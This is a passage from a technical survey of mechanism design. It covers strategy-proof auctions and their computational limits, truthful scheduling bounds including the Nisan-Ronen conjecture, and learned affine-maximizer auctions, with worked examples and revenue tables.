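This escape from Roberts' formula does not make computing any easier. Suppose an auction sells a million identical items, and call it fast if its number of steps grows with the number of digits in a million. Finding the exact best division is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard, although fast methods can get as close to the best as we like if people are honest. Dobzinski and Nisan show that any scalable strategy-proof auction that guarantees more than half the best possible total value must find the exact highest weighted sum for a large class of values.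 In this class, a single item is worthless and the second-to-last item adds nothing. Finding the exact best division is hard for this class too, so no fast, scalable auction can be strategy-proof and guarantee more than half the best total.

With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder achieves a factor of 2. For more bidders, *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014), which Dobzinski and Nisan first presented in 2007, achieves the same factor with a fixed list. They believe the limit holds without scalability but could not prove it, even for two items and two bidders.

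### What honesty costs a fast auction

Requiring an auction to be strategy-proof does not by itself reduce total value, since VCG achieves the highest total. It can reduce total value only when the auction must also be fast to compute, and proving that this loss is unavoidable has been difficult. In scheduling jobs on machines, however, strategy-proofness can rule out the best schedule even with unlimited computing.

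The first large gap came from a problem of choosing public projects, not from an auction. In *On the hardness of being truthful* (Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer, 2008), a group must choose exactly k out of m projects, such as sites for clinics. Everyone shares the result, and people's values are submodular, meaning that each extra project adds no more to a person's value than it would have added to a smaller set. If people are honest, a simple method that keeps adding the project with the largest gain reaches at least 63% of the highest total. But strategy-proof rules for two people are all affine maximizers, as *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) recounts. Fast affine maximizers do badly, and no fast strategy-proof rule can guarantee a total within a factor much better than √m of the highest, according to *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial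 Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010).

That argument first finds a formula for all strategy-proof rules and then shows that the formula is hard to compute. Auctions have no such formula, so Dobzinski's 2010 paper skips the first step and shows directly that a good strategy-proof rule would need too many questions of the form "how much is this set worth to you?". For auctions with submodular values and only such questions, Qiu and Weinberg report that the best factor is about √(m/log m), which fixed lists achieve. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) was the first to prove a gap for auctions in which bidders submit short descriptions of their values and only computing time is limited.

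Neither result settles what is possible if bidders can answer other questions, such as which set they would buy at given prices. Randomised auctions that ask this question do much better than those bounds allow. Researchers therefore also count all the messages that bidders send and ignore computing time. By that measure, the first gap between strategy-proof auctions and other methods appeared only in 2020, and it was a tiny one for two bidders. If honesty is not required, a fast method reaches 3/4 of the highest total, but a fast strategy-proof auction cannot beat 3/4 − 1/240. Both bidders have "XOS" values, which means that each has several lists of item prices and values a set at the highest total that any one list gives it.

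Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, found a larger gap with three bidders. To see why, suppose Ana wants one particular set of items, and Ben and Chen could together get a value of at most c. Ana's price p can depend only on Ben's and Chen's reports. A few messages are not enough to establish whether the items Ana doesn't want are worth c to Ben and Chen or almost nothing.

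- If these items are worth almost nothing and Ana values her set at slightly more than p, she buys it. The total is about p when c was possible.
- If they are worth c and Ana values her set at slightly less than p, she doesn't buy it. Ben and Chen's values are of a kind for which a fast method secures only c/2, when c + p was possible.

A high price helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The best compromise sets p/c equal to (c/2)/(c + p), which gives p = 0.366c, and the auction then reaches only 36.6% of the highest total in either case. A fast method that doesn't have to be strategy-proof reaches half. In the full proof, the set Ana wants is also hidden, because otherwise Ben and Chen could settle the question in a few messages.

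This gap doesn't extend to large auctions. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows that with many bidders of these kinds, no fast method can guarantee much more than a third of the highest total, even if everyone bids honestly. A 36.6% ceiling for strategy-proof auctions of that size therefore doesn't show that strategy-proofness lowers the guarantee.

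### Honest against any behaviour

Much stronger bounds exist for a stricter standard of honesty, which differs from the usual one only when an auction has several rounds. Suppose a single item goes to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, and Ana must bid first, in public. Ben might plan to bid 9 if Ana bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. If the item is worth 10 to Ana, she gains 1 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding 11. No fixed value for the item would lead Ben to follow this plan. Computer scientists call an auction "truthful" if honesty is best whenever the other bidders act according to some set of values, and reserve "dominant-strategy" for auctions in which honesty is best whatever the others do. The two standards are equivalent when bidders submit sealed reports, but collecting everything that way can require exponentially longer messages.

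Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, prove that if bidders can have any values that never fall with more items, no fast dominant-strategy auction without randomness can guarantee a total within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the highest, however small ε is. For large m this is almost as bad as a factor of m. They also prove a limit for "gross substitutes", values under which raising the price of some items never makes a bidder give up others whose prices stayed the same. For these values, VCG is truthful and reaches the highest total quickly, but a dominant-strategy auction that always reaches it needs exponentially many messages. They left open whether a fast dominant-strategy auction could come close to the highest total.

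Qiu answered in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (October 2026) that it could not. The proof starts from a threat like Ben's. If Ana can send one of two first messages, Ben's reply can reward one and punish the other. To keep Ana honest, the auction must either guarantee her a good result after her first message or make Ben commit before he sees it. In both cases the auction can make little use of later rounds, and Qiu turns it into an auction with a single round of messages, for which strong limits can be proved. The limits apply to auctions that use no randomness, never pay bidders, and never leave them worse off than if they had stayed away.

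| Bidders' values | Fast method, honesty ignored | Best known fast truthful auction | Limit for fast dominant-strategy auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that never fall with more items | √m | m/log m | m/log m |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | No better than (m/log m)^(1/5) |
| Gross substitutes | Exact | Exact (VCG) | No better than (m/log m)^(1/7) |

The entries that contain m leave out constant factors. The limit in the first row is exact up to such factors, because Qiu and Weinberg's auction with many packings is a dominant-strategy auction that reaches it. The limit for gross substitutes grows slowly, since m/log m must grow 128-fold for its seventh root to double, but it still means that no fixed share of the highest total can be guaranteed. Chance again makes a difference, since for the first kind of values Dobzinski and colleagues mention a randomised dominant-strategy auction that comes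 within a factor of about √m of the highest total.

For fast truthful auctions that use no randomness, the gap between √m and m/log m in the first row of the table remains open. Some researchers conjecture that fixed lists are the best possible, and no one has found a fast auction that beats them in the table's settings. Dobzinski and colleagues mention one successful design without a fixed list, by Bartal, Gonen and Nisan, but it needs several copies of each item. For identical items, triage auctions come closer to the highest total than any fast fixed list, but they need exponentially many messages. Ron and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a formula for all truthful auctions, because there are too many bizarre ones.

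Qiu notes that the m/log m limit holds for a truthful auction that uses no randomness if honesty is each bidder's best choice however the others behave, if it picks the outcome with the highest total value from a fixed list, if it asks bidders only what sets of items are worth to them, or if it needs little computing time. An auction that beat this limit would have to lack all four features, and nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

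## Scheduling work on machines that can lie

VCG is less useful to a planner who wants something other than a high total. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) proposed what became the standard example. A planner must divide tasks among n machines with different owners, and only a machine's owner knows how long it needs for each task. Nisan and Ronen were thinking of computers on the internet, which could take over each other's work if their owners had a reason to allow it.

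Each unit of running time costs an owner one unit of money, so an owner's utility is the payment received minus the machine's running time. The planner wants the last task to finish as early as possible. This finishing time, called the makespan, is the running time of the busiest machine.

In the terms of Roberts' theorem, the options are the ways of dividing the tasks, and an owner's value for an option is minus the time their machine would spend. An affine maximizer therefore minimises a weighted sum of running times, adjusted by the offsets, whereas the planner wants to minimise the largest running time.

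### What VCG costs

VCG gives each task to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays its owner the second-shortest reported time. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines. Machine 1 needs 1 hour per task, and each of the others needs 1.01 hours.

| Schedule | Total running time | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| VCG: all ten tasks on machine 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One task on each machine | 10.09 | 1.01 |

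VCG's schedule saves 0.09 hours of total work but takes almost ten times as long as necessary to finish. With n machines and n tasks, this ratio approaches n as the machines' speeds become more alike.

With n machines, VCG's finishing time is at most n times the shortest possible. It can't exceed the machines' total running time under VCG, which is the lowest total of any schedule. In the schedule that finishes earliest, no machine runs for longer than the finishing time, so the total is at most n times that.

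An offset that favours spreading the tasks out would help in this example but, as in auctions, no fixed offset works at every scale.

### Why no mechanism always finds the best schedule

Nisan and Ronen proved, using only two machines, that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose tasks A, B, C and D each take 1 hour on either machine, and the mechanism gives A and B to machine 1 and C and D to machine 2. Then machine 1's times change.

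| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 1, after | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Machine 1 now takes less time on A and B and more on C and D, so by weak monotonicity it must keep exactly A and B. Machine 2 still does C and D and finishes after 2 hours. If machine 1 did C as well, all four tasks would be done in 1.03 hours. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers brings the ratio of these two times as close to 2 as we like, and similar changes work if the mechanism starts with a different division.

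This argument is much weaker with three or more machines. Weak monotonicity fixes which tasks machine 1 gets, but the mechanism can still reassign the remaining tasks among the other machines.

### Which rules are possible

Roberts' theorem doesn't apply directly to scheduling. Owners care only about their own machine's tasks, and the time for a set of tasks is the sum of the times for each. There are ten billion ways to divide ten tasks among ten machines, but ten numbers determine an owner's values for all of them. The proof of the theorem relies on being able to make all but two or three options extremely bad for everyone, which is impossible with these values.

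Some strategy-proof rules are not affine maximizers. With two machines, a mechanism can decide each task separately. Each decision is then a choice between two options, where any cutoff works. For example, machine 1 could get a task whenever its time is less than the square of machine 2's time. If machine 1 needs 3 hours and machine 2 needs 2, machine 1 gets the task and its owner receives 4.

*A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali, 2008) showed that every strategy-proof mechanism for two machines splits the tasks into groups and handles each group independently. It assigns a task that is alone in its group by a cutoff, as in the example, and a group of two or more by Roberts' formula, with fixed weights and an offset for each way of dividing the group. VCG is therefore the only strategy-proof mechanism that achieves a factor of 2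 for two machines.

The result assumes that times can be negative and that each owner can obtain any set of tasks by reporting extreme times. Without the second assumption, other rules are possible, such as giving every task to the machine with the lowest total time. But this rule can be much slower than necessary. If machine 1 needs 0 hours for task A and 1 hour for task B, and machine 2 needs 1 hour for A and 0 for B, the work could finish immediately, but the rule gives both tasks to one machine, which takes an hour.

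With three machines, the owner of machine 1 can also influence which of the other two gets a task, because that choice makes no difference to the owner. Christodoulou and colleagues conjectured that a similar division into groups holds for any number of machines, but nobody had found such a characterisation by 2020.

### From 2 to n

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a factor below n. They proved it only for mechanisms that offer each owner a separate price for each task. Suppose there are n² tasks and every machine needs 1 hour for each. Some machine gets at least n of them, so its owner's price for each of these must be at least 1. Now suppose the machine's time for n of these tasks falls slightly below 1, and its time for every other task falls to almost zero. The owner profits from each of the n tasks, so the machine takes them all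 and runs for almost n hours. Spreading them over the n machines would take about one hour.

A general mechanism can make the price of one task depend on which others a machine gets, and the lower bounds for such mechanisms rose slowly. The first improvement raised the bound to 1 + √2, about 2.41. Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it to 2.618 in *A lower bound of 1 + φ for truthful scheduling mechanisms*, and this remained the best bound for more than a decade. In 2020, Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças reached 2.755 in *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling*, and Dobzinski and Shaulker reached 3 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling*.

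These bounds still allowed for a mechanism that was never more than about three times slower than necessary, even with thousands of machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács ruled this out in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) by proving a bound of 1 + √(n − 1), which is 11 for 101 machines. Three years later they proved the full conjecture.

### The idea of the proof

*A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. Every pair of machines has a great many such tasks, and at first one machine of the pair needs no time. The best schedule then finishes at time 0, and tasks left in this state never delay it.

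Suppose either machine 1 or machine 2 can do a task, and all other times are fixed. If machine 2 needs z hours, machine 1 gets the task when its time is below some threshold. Under VCG the threshold is z. A mechanism that favours machine 1 might set it at 2z, but then machine 2's threshold is only z/2 when machine 1 needs z hours. The two thresholds add up to 2.5z. Young's inequality for pairs of inverse functions implies that over a range of z the two thresholds add up to at least 2z on average.

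There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of machines, so the sum of all the thresholds averages at least n(n − 1)z. Therefore, for some z, one machine, called the root, has thresholds against its n − 1 partners that add up to at least (n − 1)z, apart from a small error.

The proof selects one task that the root shares with each partner, where each partner needs z hours, and raises the root's times on these tasks to just below the thresholds. If the root still gets every task, it runs for about (n − 1)z hours, whereas the partners could have finished in z hours by doing one task each. Adding a z-hour task that only the root can do increases the root's total to about nz hours without delaying the best schedule, which gives the factor n.

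However, the root may not get every task, because each threshold applies when only one of its times rises. Suppose the root shares two tasks with partners that need 1 hour for each, and an affine rule gives the root a bonus of 0.5 for taking both. If its time for one task is zero, it gets both as long as the other takes less than 1.5 hours. But if both of its times are 1.4 hours, it gets neither, because 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 is more than the partners' total of 2.

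Most of the proof shows that, with enough interchangeable tasks for each pair of machines, some selection avoids this problem. It adds partners one at a time and uses known results for two machines and two tasks. If the mechanism handles two interchangeable tasks independently, replacing one with the other solves the problem. If it links them by an affine formula, its boundaries shift linearly as a partner's time changes. The proof can then move the problem into a selection with fewer partners, where an earlier step has excluded it.

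The proof of the conjecture needs only a partial formula for strategy-proof mechanisms with two machines, although many researchers had believed it would require progress towards a formula for n machines. The proof also holds for mechanisms with unlimited computing time, so the loss comes entirely from strategy-proofness.

### Assigning tasks by chance

Nisan and Ronen's mechanism for two machines uses a coin toss to pick a favoured machine for each task. That machine gets the task unless it would take more than 4/3 as long as the other machine. Owners do best by reporting their times truthfully, even if they know how the coins landed. The expected finishing time is at most 7/4 of the best possible, whereas no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee a factor below 2. For two tasks that each take one machine 1 hour and the other 1.01 hours, the expected finishing time is 1.51 hours,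 compared with 2 under VCG.

For more machines, a good method is to choose each task's machine at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/t², where t is the machine's reported time for that task. A longer reported time lowers the chance of getting the task, and suitable payments make honesty best on average over the draws. Suppose one machine needs a hours for a task that the best schedule gives to another machine, which needs b hours. The task adds at most

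a · b²/(a² + b²) = b · ab/(a² + b²) ≤ b/2

to the first machine's expected running time. If the best schedule finishes at time T, the tasks it gives to the other n − 1 machines add at most (n − 1)T/2. The first machine's own tasks add at most T, so its expected running time is at most (n + 1)T/2.

The busiest machine in a particular draw may run for longer than that, because it can be assigned more work than average. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) links the draws for different tasks to keep each machine's running time close to its average. With seven or more machines, the expected finishing time is then also within a factor of (n + 1)/2 of the best.

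For more than two decades, nobody could rule out a randomised mechanism with a constant factor, because the best lower bound was 2 − 1/n. In September 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) proved a bound of about 0.085(n − 1) in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, for mechanisms that choose at random from a list of deterministic strategy-proof ones. In November, three papers raised the bound to (n + 1)/2, even for mechanisms where honesty is best only on average over the draws. They are Li's paper, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* by Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026). AI systems helped develop the proofs in all three papers, and Li credits ChatGPT with finding the main proof in the first.

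The difficult case again has a root machine that shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines and has one task of its own. Every task takes 1 hour. If the mechanism treats machines alike, a shared task that is the only one to schedule is equally likely to go to either of its two machines. If these chances stay the same when all the tasks are present, the root's expected running time is 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours, although all the work could be finished in 1 hour if the other machines did the shared tasks.

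A mechanism could identify the root from the other tasks and give it less work. To prevent this, the second Anastasiadis paper adds many filler tasks that some machine can do in zero time, and averages the mechanism's choices over different numbers of fillers. Averaging preserves honesty and the guaranteed factor, and makes the fillers irrelevant. Honesty for both machines sharing each task then implies that the root keeps nearly half of the shared tasks. Li shows that the mechanism can be replaced by one in which each machine's chance of getting a task depends only on the times for that task, without worsening the factor.

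| Machines | Best factor without chance | Best factor with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | Between 3.5 and 3.625 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

The last column comes from Li and covers mechanisms where honesty is best on average over the random draws. Letting machines split tasks doesn't help much either, since the best factor is then exactly (n + 1)/2.

### Easier versions of the problem

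These factors describe the worst case. *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling* (Mu'alem, 2026) recounts a result by Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou for times drawn independently at random, with the same distribution on every machine for a given task. Each machine is then equally likely to be the fastest, so VCG spreads the tasks out, and its loss grows only like log n / log log n. But knowing the probabilities does not always make the best schedule achievable. Mu'alem constructs a case with two machines and two tasks in which the expected finishing time is at least nearly 4/3 times the best, even if honesty only has to be best on average over the other machine's possible times.

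Restricting the possible times can help more. If task sizes are public and machines differ only in speed, a strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the best schedule. For the case where every time is one of two publicly known numbers, Lavi and Swamy found a deterministic mechanism that guarantees a factor of 2, and showed that no deterministic mechanism can guarantee a factor below 1.1.

Nisan and Ronen found a way to reach the best schedule with no limits on the times, if the planner can measure how long each task actually took before paying. The planner reimburses each owner for their machine's measured running time and adds a bonus that falls by one unit for every hour the schedule takes. The planner calculates the schedule's length from the owner's measured times and the other owners' reports. An owner's utility then depends only on how early the work finishes, so a lie that delays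 the finish lowers the owner's utility by the length of the delay.

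## Auctions tuned by machine learning

A seller usually wants revenue, and VCG may bring in very little. If Ana values a painting at 100 and Ben values it at 1, VCG sells it to Ana for 1. The seller can earn more by choosing different weights and offsets in Roberts' formula. Bidders still do best by bidding honestly under any positive weights and any offsets, provided the seller fixes them before seeing the bids.

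In 1981, Roger Myerson found the strategy-proof auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item and bidders with independent values. Nobody has a general answer for several items. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson note in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) that the best auction is unknown even for two bidders and two items when every value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

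### Raising revenue with an offset

Suppose Ana and Ben bid for a desk and a lamp, and both items together are worth the sum of their separate values.

| | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 |

VCG sells the desk to Ana for 1 and the lamp to Ben for 2, so the seller earns 3. The seller could instead add an offset of 5 to each of the two options in which one bidder gets everything.

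| Option | Total value | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the desk, Ben the lamp | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Ana gets both | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Ben gets both | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The items go to the same people as before, but the payments rise. Without Ana, Ben would get both items with a score of 14. With her, his part of the score is 8, so she pays 14 − 8 = 6. By the same calculation, Ben pays 17 − 10 = 7. The seller earns 13, and both bidders still gain from taking part.

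As long as the items go to different bidders, raising the offset by 1 adds 2 to the revenue. If the offset exceeds 6, Ana gets both items for 9, including the lamp, which she values at 2 and Ben values at 8.

The seller has to choose the offset without knowing Ana's and Ben's values. Suppose that half the time their values are the ones above, and the other half Ana values the desk at 6 and the lamp at 4, while Ben values the desk at 4 and the lamp at 5.

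| Offset for selling everything to one bidder | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first set of values | 3 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Revenue, second set of values | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The best offset is just below 6, where the average comes close to 12.

An offset for leaving an item unsold works as a reserve price, the least the seller will accept. Giving a weak bidder extra weight makes a strong bidder pay more. If only one item is for sale and Ben's weight is twice Ana's, Ana pays twice Ben's value when she wins.

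### Searching over weights and offsets

Tuomas Sandholm and Anton Likhodedov started automating this search in 2004. Their method needs only a sample of values that bidders might have, and it adjusts the weights and offsets to increase revenue on that sample. Curry and colleagues say the gain over VCG can be significant.

The difficulty is the number of offsets, since there is one for each way of dividing the items. If items can go unsold, there are (n + 1)^m ways to divide m items among n bidders. Three bidders and ten items already give more than a million.

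One of the two changes Curry and colleagues made to the method was to let an option be a lottery, such as the desk for certain and a 40% chance of the lamp. Training tunes these chances along with the weights and offsets. Lotteries can raise revenue because they let the seller offer more choices at intermediate prices. Bidding honestly is then best for bidders who care only about their average gain.

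Second, they tune all the parameters at once by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect revenue and adjusts them all to increase it. This is awkward in the desk and lamp example because revenue climbs steadily until the offset reaches 6 and then drops, and the slope below 6 doesn't indicate the drop. During training, Curry and colleagues therefore replace the winning option with a blend of all the options, weighted heavily towards those with higher scores. The finished auction uses the exact formula, so the blending doesn't affect bidders' incentive to be honest.

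Curry and colleagues train their auctions to maximise the average total payment when everyone bids honestly. A typical run starts with 2,048 or 4,096 random lotteries and takes 9,000 steps, each with 32,768 fresh sets of values. In one finished auction, only ten of the 2,048 lotteries ever won, so the whole auction fits on one page. They report revenue that matches or beats that of earlier methods. They kept the weights at 1 in these tests because the bidders were alike.

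*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMenuNet, which uses a neural network to produce the auction's parameters. The network takes public descriptions of the bidders and items and outputs a fixed-length list of lotteries, an offset for each lottery, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The auction stays strategy-proof because the network never receives the bids. The network is again trained to maximise expected revenue. Because it works from descriptions, it can also handle auctions with more bidders or items than it was trained on.

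Duan and colleagues report higher revenue than other strategy-proof methods, and nearly as much as RegretNet, a 2019 method by Dütting and colleagues that doesn't guarantee honest bidding. RegretNet is a neural network that turns bids directly into an allocation and payments. Its training rewards revenue and penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying. The penalty makes regret small but doesn't eliminate it. In *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025) extended this approach to bidders whose value for a bundle differs from the sum of their values for its items, and earned more revenue than the benchmark auctions they tested. But this comparison favours the method, because the revenue figures assume honest bids and the auction leaves bidders some reason to lie.

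### When one bidder's value reveals another's

In an affine maximizer auction, a winner's payment never falls when another bidder's value rises. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia et al., 2026) gives an example where this loses the seller revenue. Ana's value for an item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Ben's value is always 1 minus hers. If Ben bids 0.3, the seller can infer that the item is worth 0.7 to Ana and should charge her 0.7, so her payment should fall as Ben's bid rises.

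VCG charges the winner 0.3 in this example, and its average revenue is 0.25. A reserve price of 0.5 raises the average to 0.5. The highest possible average is 0.75, reached when the winner always pays their full value.

Sun and colleagues keep the affine formula for choosing the winner and add a second charge to each bidder's payment. This charge depends only on the other bidders' reports, so it can't give anyone a reason to lie. In the example, Ana's charge would be 1 − 2b when Ben bids b, or zero if b is above 0.5. If Ben bids 0.3, the charge is 0.4 and Ana pays 0.7 in total.

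But Ana owes the 0.4 whether she wins or not. If the seller is wrong about how the bidders' values are connected, she could pay for nothing. Training therefore maximises revenue minus a penalty for leaving honest bidders worse off than if they had stayed away. After training, any bidder who would still lose by taking part may withdraw, receiving and paying nothing. Bidding honestly is still best when bidders can withdraw. But the final choice no longer has to maximise a weighted sum, because the extra charge can be any function of the other bids and now determines who withdraws.

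Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated bidders. Each item had a total value between 0.5 and 1, split at random among the bidders, so a high value for one bidder meant lower values for the rest. The table gives average revenue, with the exit in place for their own method.

| Bidders and items | Correlation | VCG | Items sold separately, with learned prices | AMenuNet | With the extra charge |
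|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Strong | 0.270 | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.826 |
| 2 and 5 | Strong | 0.677 | 1.969 | 1.881 | 2.269 |
| 3 and 10 | Strong | 1.757 | 3.312 | 3.136 | 3.562 |
| 5 and 5 | Strong | 0.941 | 1.267 | 1.212 | 1.308 |
| 2 and 2 | Weak | 0.468 | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.700 |
| 2 and 5 | Weak | 1.172 | 1.673 | 1.736 | 1.893 |
| 3 and 10 | Weak | 2.280 | 2.646 | 2.871 | 2.929 |
| 5 and 5 | Weak | 0.938 | 0.982 | 1.024 | 1.033 |

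When the correlation is strong, the extra charge adds 8% to 21% to AMenuNet's revenue. When the correlation is weak, it adds 7% to 9% with two bidders and only 1% or 2% with three or five. For a single item and independent bidders, Sun and colleagues prove that the charge adds no revenue to the best affine auction without lotteries. They also warn that bidders with the same value may face different prices, and that bidders who understand the scheme could collude to lower their charges.

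### What the formula leaves out

Designers choose the affine family here for convenience. Roberts' theorem doesn't require it, because bidders in these auctions care only about what they themselves receive. Duan and colleagues defend the choice by citing the 2003 "almost" affine result of Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, which depends on an extra condition. Curry and colleagues more cautiously note that the family may not contain the highest-revenue auction.

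It sometimes doesn't, even for one item. Myerson's auction gives each bidder a "virtual value",

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if it is positive. Suppose Ana's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her virtual value is 2a − 1, which is linear in her value a. Let Ben's value be the higher of two such draws. His virtual value is 1.5b − 0.5/b, which is not linear. To beat a bid of 0.58 from Ben, Ana must bid about 0.5. To beat 0.8 she must bid about 0.79, and to match a bid of 1 she must bid 1. Those points don't lie on a straight line, so no weights and offsets reproduce the auction.

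*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) drops the weighted sum and keeps only the price lists that every strategy-proof mechanism must have. For each bidder, a neural network turns the other bidders' reports into a menu of bundles or lotteries with prices, and the bidder gets the option that is best for them given their reported values. This makes the auction exactly strategy-proof.

The hard part is that Ana and Ben may both choose the desk. This can't happen with an affine maximizer, where the option with the highest score is also the best buy for every bidder. After training, *GemNet* uses an optimisation program to adjust the menus until the choices are compatible. The program is demanding, and Sun and colleagues left *GemNet* out of their comparison because it was too complex to implement. *GemNet* also covers only bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its parts or who want a single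 item. In those settings it earned more than all earlier strategy-proof methods.

### Certified limits on revenue

Even when a method earns more revenue than every rival, the comparison doesn't show how much more is possible. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates upper limits on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction in which bidders never lose by taking part.

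A sale to one buyer shows the idea. The buyer values a painting at 1 or 2, with equal probability. Let x₁ and p₁ be the chance of getting the painting and the payment for a buyer who reports 1, and x₂ and p₂ the same for a buyer who reports 2. A buyer with a value of 2 must not gain by reporting 1, so

p₂ ≤ 2x₂ − 2x₁ + p₁.

A buyer with a value of 1 must not lose by taking part, so p₁ ≤ x₁. The expected revenue is half of p₁ + p₂. Putting the first condition into this and then the second gives

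(p₁ + p₂)/2 ≤ x₂ − x₁ + p₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

A fixed price of 1 is optimal because it earns 1 on average, and no selling method can earn more.

The proof combines the honesty and participation conditions, multiplied by 1/2 and 1 respectively, so that the payments cancel. With several bidders and items there are too many conditions to combine by hand, so Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to choose the multipliers. They build it so that the payments always cancel, which means that a badly trained network gives a limit that is too high but still valid. They calculate with values on a grid of up to 50 levels per item, then convert the result into a limit for continuous values. The conversion is exact for uniform values. Other distributions need a correction that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

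The table compares average revenue for two items when all values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The auctions in the first two rows are affine maximizers whose average revenue can be calculated exactly. The remaining rows come from Jiang and colleagues.

| | 2 bidders | 3 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Reserve price of 0.5 for each item | 0.833 | 1.063 |
| *GemNet* | 0.876 | 1.079 |
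| Certified limit | 0.892 | 1.120 |
| RegretNet | 0.908 | 1.111 |

With two bidders, RegretNet's revenue is above the limit, so no strategy-proof auction could earn it. With three, its revenue is below the limit, so the comparison doesn't show whether a strategy-proof auction could earn it. The revenue in *GemNet* is within 1.8% of the limit for two bidders and 3.7% for three. Some of that gap may come from the grid, because the limit for two bidders was still falling when the grid grew from 25 levels to 50.

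The limits also show that the affine formula loses little revenue in these two cases. A plain reserve price, which one offset per unsold item provides, earns at least 93% of what any strategy-proof auction could, so the best affine auction must earn at least that much. The loss could be much larger with correlated values or more items. Sun and colleagues prove that affine auctions without lotteries can earn an arbitrarily small share of the best revenue when values are correlated.

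### Advertisements in generated images

In October 2026, two groups applied these methods to advertising in content that AI generates or arranges. *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) studies an image generator that places several advertisers' products in one scene. The options are 19 ways of dividing prominence between the products, such as 95% for one and 5% for the other, and a 20th with no advertisement.

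For each division, the platform estimates how likely viewers are to want to click on each product. One AI model describes how the product appears in sample images, and another scores the description for prominence, brand visibility, fit with the scene and how well the scene conveys the product's use. These estimates are public, but each advertiser's value for a unit of click interest is private and can differ between divisions. The platform multiplies each reported value by the public estimate, adds up the results with learned weights and offsets, and picks the division with the highest total. Training maximises expected payments, using the same kind of blending as Curry and colleagues.

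Here all advertisers share the same image, and each can value every division separately, which comes much closer to the conditions of Roberts' theorem than an ordinary auction does. The proof requires that an advertiser be able to place high values on two or three divisions and zero on the others, and that is possible here. If values had no upper limit, any strategy-proof rule without lotteries that used at least three of the divisions would have to choose among them by maximising a weighted sum. The platform would then lose little by restricting itself to that formula.

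| Advertisers | Values for different divisions | VCG | Fixed offsets | Learned weights and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Change smoothly | 0.159 | 0.404 | 0.424 |
| 2 | Independent | 0.370 | 0.565 | 0.854 |
| 3 | Change smoothly | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| 3 | Independent | 0.350 | 0.603 | 0.909 |

The fixed offsets are a simple rule borrowed from Myerson's auction for uniform values. Learning improves on this rule by about 50% when an advertiser's values for neighbouring divisions are unrelated, but by only 4% or 5% when they change smoothly. Smooth change seems more realistic, since an advertiser is unlikely to value 50% of an image very differently from 55%.

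The revenue figures come from simulations with made-up values, without bids from real advertisers or clicks from real users. Su and colleagues did generate the images, and had ten trained people rate 1,000 of them. The AI scores agreed moderately well with those ratings (a correlation of 0.67).

### Advertisements in a feed

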